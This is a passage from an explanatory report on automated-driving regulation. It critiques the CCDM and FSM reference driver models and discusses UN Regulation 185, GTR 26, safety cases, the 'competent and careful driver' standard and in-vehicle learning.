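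Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM is neither competent nor careful and that the FSM may be too careful. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. Three crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate, but the difference in timing is unlikely to be due to chance. Their method somewhat exaggerates the CCDM's delay, because they dated the human response from when the car's deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s², which lifting a foot from the accelerator can cause, while the CCDM's response starts with braking.

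The choice of events makes the FSM's braking look earlier, relative to human drivers, than it might in a fairer comparison. SHRP2 identified near-crashes partly by using software to detect hard braking. A driver who anticipated the cut-in and eased off early would not have braked hard, so the event might never have entered the sample. The sample therefore consists of drivers who responded late enough to need an emergency manoeuvre. Two-thirds of them were under 35, compared with about one-third of American licence holders. A careful driver might well have braked before they did, as the FSM did.

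The comparison also records when each reference driver started to brake but not how hard it braked at first. Braking at 0.5 m/s² two seconds early is different from braking hard two seconds early. The timing results therefore don't show the proportional response that Mattas and colleagues consider the FSM's main advantage. Their finding about cars that never left their lanes is better evidence of oversensitivity.

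Olleja and colleagues recommend that the CCDM include a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed. Shortening its reaction time by half a second would make it brake about as early as people do in a typical cut-in, but it would respond too early to slow cut-ins and still be slow to respond to fast ones. The model lacks a variable that human drivers seem to use, so no setting of its parameters can reproduce their behaviour.

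### Why regulators want a readable benchmark

A regulator could instead train a neural network on data from careful drivers and use it as the reference. With fixed weights and a fixed random seed, the network would also give repeatable results, but an engineer who disputed a result would have little basis for challenging it. The CCDM's results follow from a few parameters with physical units, and anyone can rerun it, since open-source versions of both models exist for the simulator that Olleja and colleagues used. This let them trace three crashes to a fixed delay and a missing variable.

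Manufacturers also want such clarity, because they have to know before a test what will count as passing it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, points out that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable.

A model's values can be easy to read and still be wrong. Olleja and colleagues note that Regulation 157 lists the CCDM's values without giving sources or reasons, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some of the background. A fixed formula also makes the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes look sharper than it is. Careful drivers differ in their reactions, so in the worked example some would avoid the crash from 14 m and others would crash from 17 m. A reference model could instead return a probability, such as four in five careful drivers avoiding a crash, but regulators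 would then have to decide whether that is enough.

A rule-based model's low expressiveness matters less here than in simulated traffic, because the benchmark has to represent only one kind of driver. But it must represent that driver in emergencies, for which everyday recordings provide little evidence. Olleja and colleagues therefore want regulators to validate reference models on crashes and near-crashes as well as on normal driving. They also mention NIEON, a newer Waymo model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. In NIEON, the driver's response builds up as events contradict the driver's expectations, so the reaction time varies with the situation.

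### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

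Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. This is longer than the wait of about a month expected in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The global version needs national legislation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

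The new rules contain far fewer fixed tests than Regulation 157. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, reports that Japan's representative presented the drafts in March 2026 and explained that they rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

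A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, observes that the draft set no single performance figure. The manufacturer makes claims and supports them with arguments and evidence. For instance, it might claim that its car avoids every motorway cut-in crash that an attentive human could avoid. It would argue for this by comparing the car with a reference driver in simulation. The evidence would have to include the results, proof that the simulator is realistic, and some reason to believe that the reference driver behaves like an attentive human.

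GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global version, in which the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and reporting on them. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of simple warning measures for this purpose, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, which triggers braking in the CCDM, scored 0.83.

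### Who is a competent and careful driver?

Regulation 185 still compares automated systems with a human driver. The draft, as quoted in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the British Department for Transport, requires a system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 uses the same phrase but expresses it as a pair of formulas, whereas the draft treats it as a general concept.

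The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the phrase gives no baseline and no way to show that a vehicle matches it. It would prefer measurable criteria for particular scenarios. The group supports the global regulation overall. Its members have an interest in precise limits, because a vague duty could expose them to lawsuits, but the objection is sound. Regulation 157 already comes close to what the group wants, though the near-crash results show that a measurable standard can be based on the wrong driver.

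The January 2026 draft also contained absolute duties, including one that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". This resembles the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is also limited to collisions that the car causes. The Alliance replies that hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the laws of physics make an absolute ban unachievable. It prefers to rely on the draft's general principle that the system must be free from unreasonable risk.

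Manufacturers can still use reference models under the new rules, but they may not have to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, which treats the competent and careful driver as a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply this comparator, taking national differences into account. For example, they could compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both. The proposal does not favour either method. The forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

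This flexibility lets a manufacturer use a better model than the CCDM as soon as one exists, but also lets it pick a lenient one. In the worked example, crashes from gaps up to 4 m longer are excused if the reference driver reacts half a second later. An assessor therefore has to examine the reference driver as closely as the vehicle, and assessors in different countries may reach different conclusions.

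Britain is leaning towards the behavioural approach. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also requires a standard at least as high as careful and competent human driving. The Department for Transport proposes to set the standard at that level and argues that this is higher than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It rejects a higher standard partly because nobody has defined one that can be measured. In workshops, members of the public found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but they could easily describe how such a driver behaves, and one suggested using the advanced driving test.

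Descriptions of behaviour can cover duties that the CCDM ignores, such as obeying traffic laws or anticipating a child who might step out from behind a bus, but they are harder to turn into a repeatable test. The Alliance complains, for example, that the draft's term "behavioral competency" has no method of measurement and no definition of a pass.

### Learning inside the vehicle

A safety case describes the system that the manufacturer tested. If a neural network kept changing its weights on the road, the evidence would gradually stop applying to it. Regulators have left at least part of this problem for later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group's list of work for its second phase includes "software parameter adaptation", system updates and end-to-end AI. The new group's first meeting is due to start on 7 December 2026, and it has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

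The published summary of that list does not define "software parameter adaptation", so it is unclear whether the term covers a car that estimates other drivers' parameters online, as the particle filter does. There are good reasons to treat such estimation differently from learning, because the filter's formulas and the car's own driving rules stay the same throughout the drive. The filter only updates its estimate of another driver's desired speed or willingness to yield, much as a tracking system updates its estimate of another car's position.

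The difference also affects what an assessor can check before approval. If a planner estimates another driver's willingness to yield as a number between 0 and 1, the manufacturer can test the planner across that whole range, including cases where the estimate is wrong. Nobody can test every combination of values that thousands of changing network weights might take. A car that kept its estimates after each trip and used them to change its assumptions about drivers in general would be harder to assess, because its behaviour on the same road could differ from one month to the next even though its formulas had not changed.

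Black-box planners raise concerns even if their weights are fixed. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledged that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but worried about how opaque their decisions are, whether their behaviour is reproducible, and how investigators would find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed regulating the manufacturer's process instead, with controls on data, model development, testing and changes. This would avoid the need for special tests for AI products and a new approval for each updated model.

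Japan's concerns about reproducibility and accident investigation are much the same as the reasons for using a readable reference driver. The Dutch approach would suit a fast-changing network better, but its protection would depend on how well manufacturers and auditors do their work. A sound process can produce a faulty update, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows, so regulators would probably still want some fixed scenarios for comparing each software version with the next.
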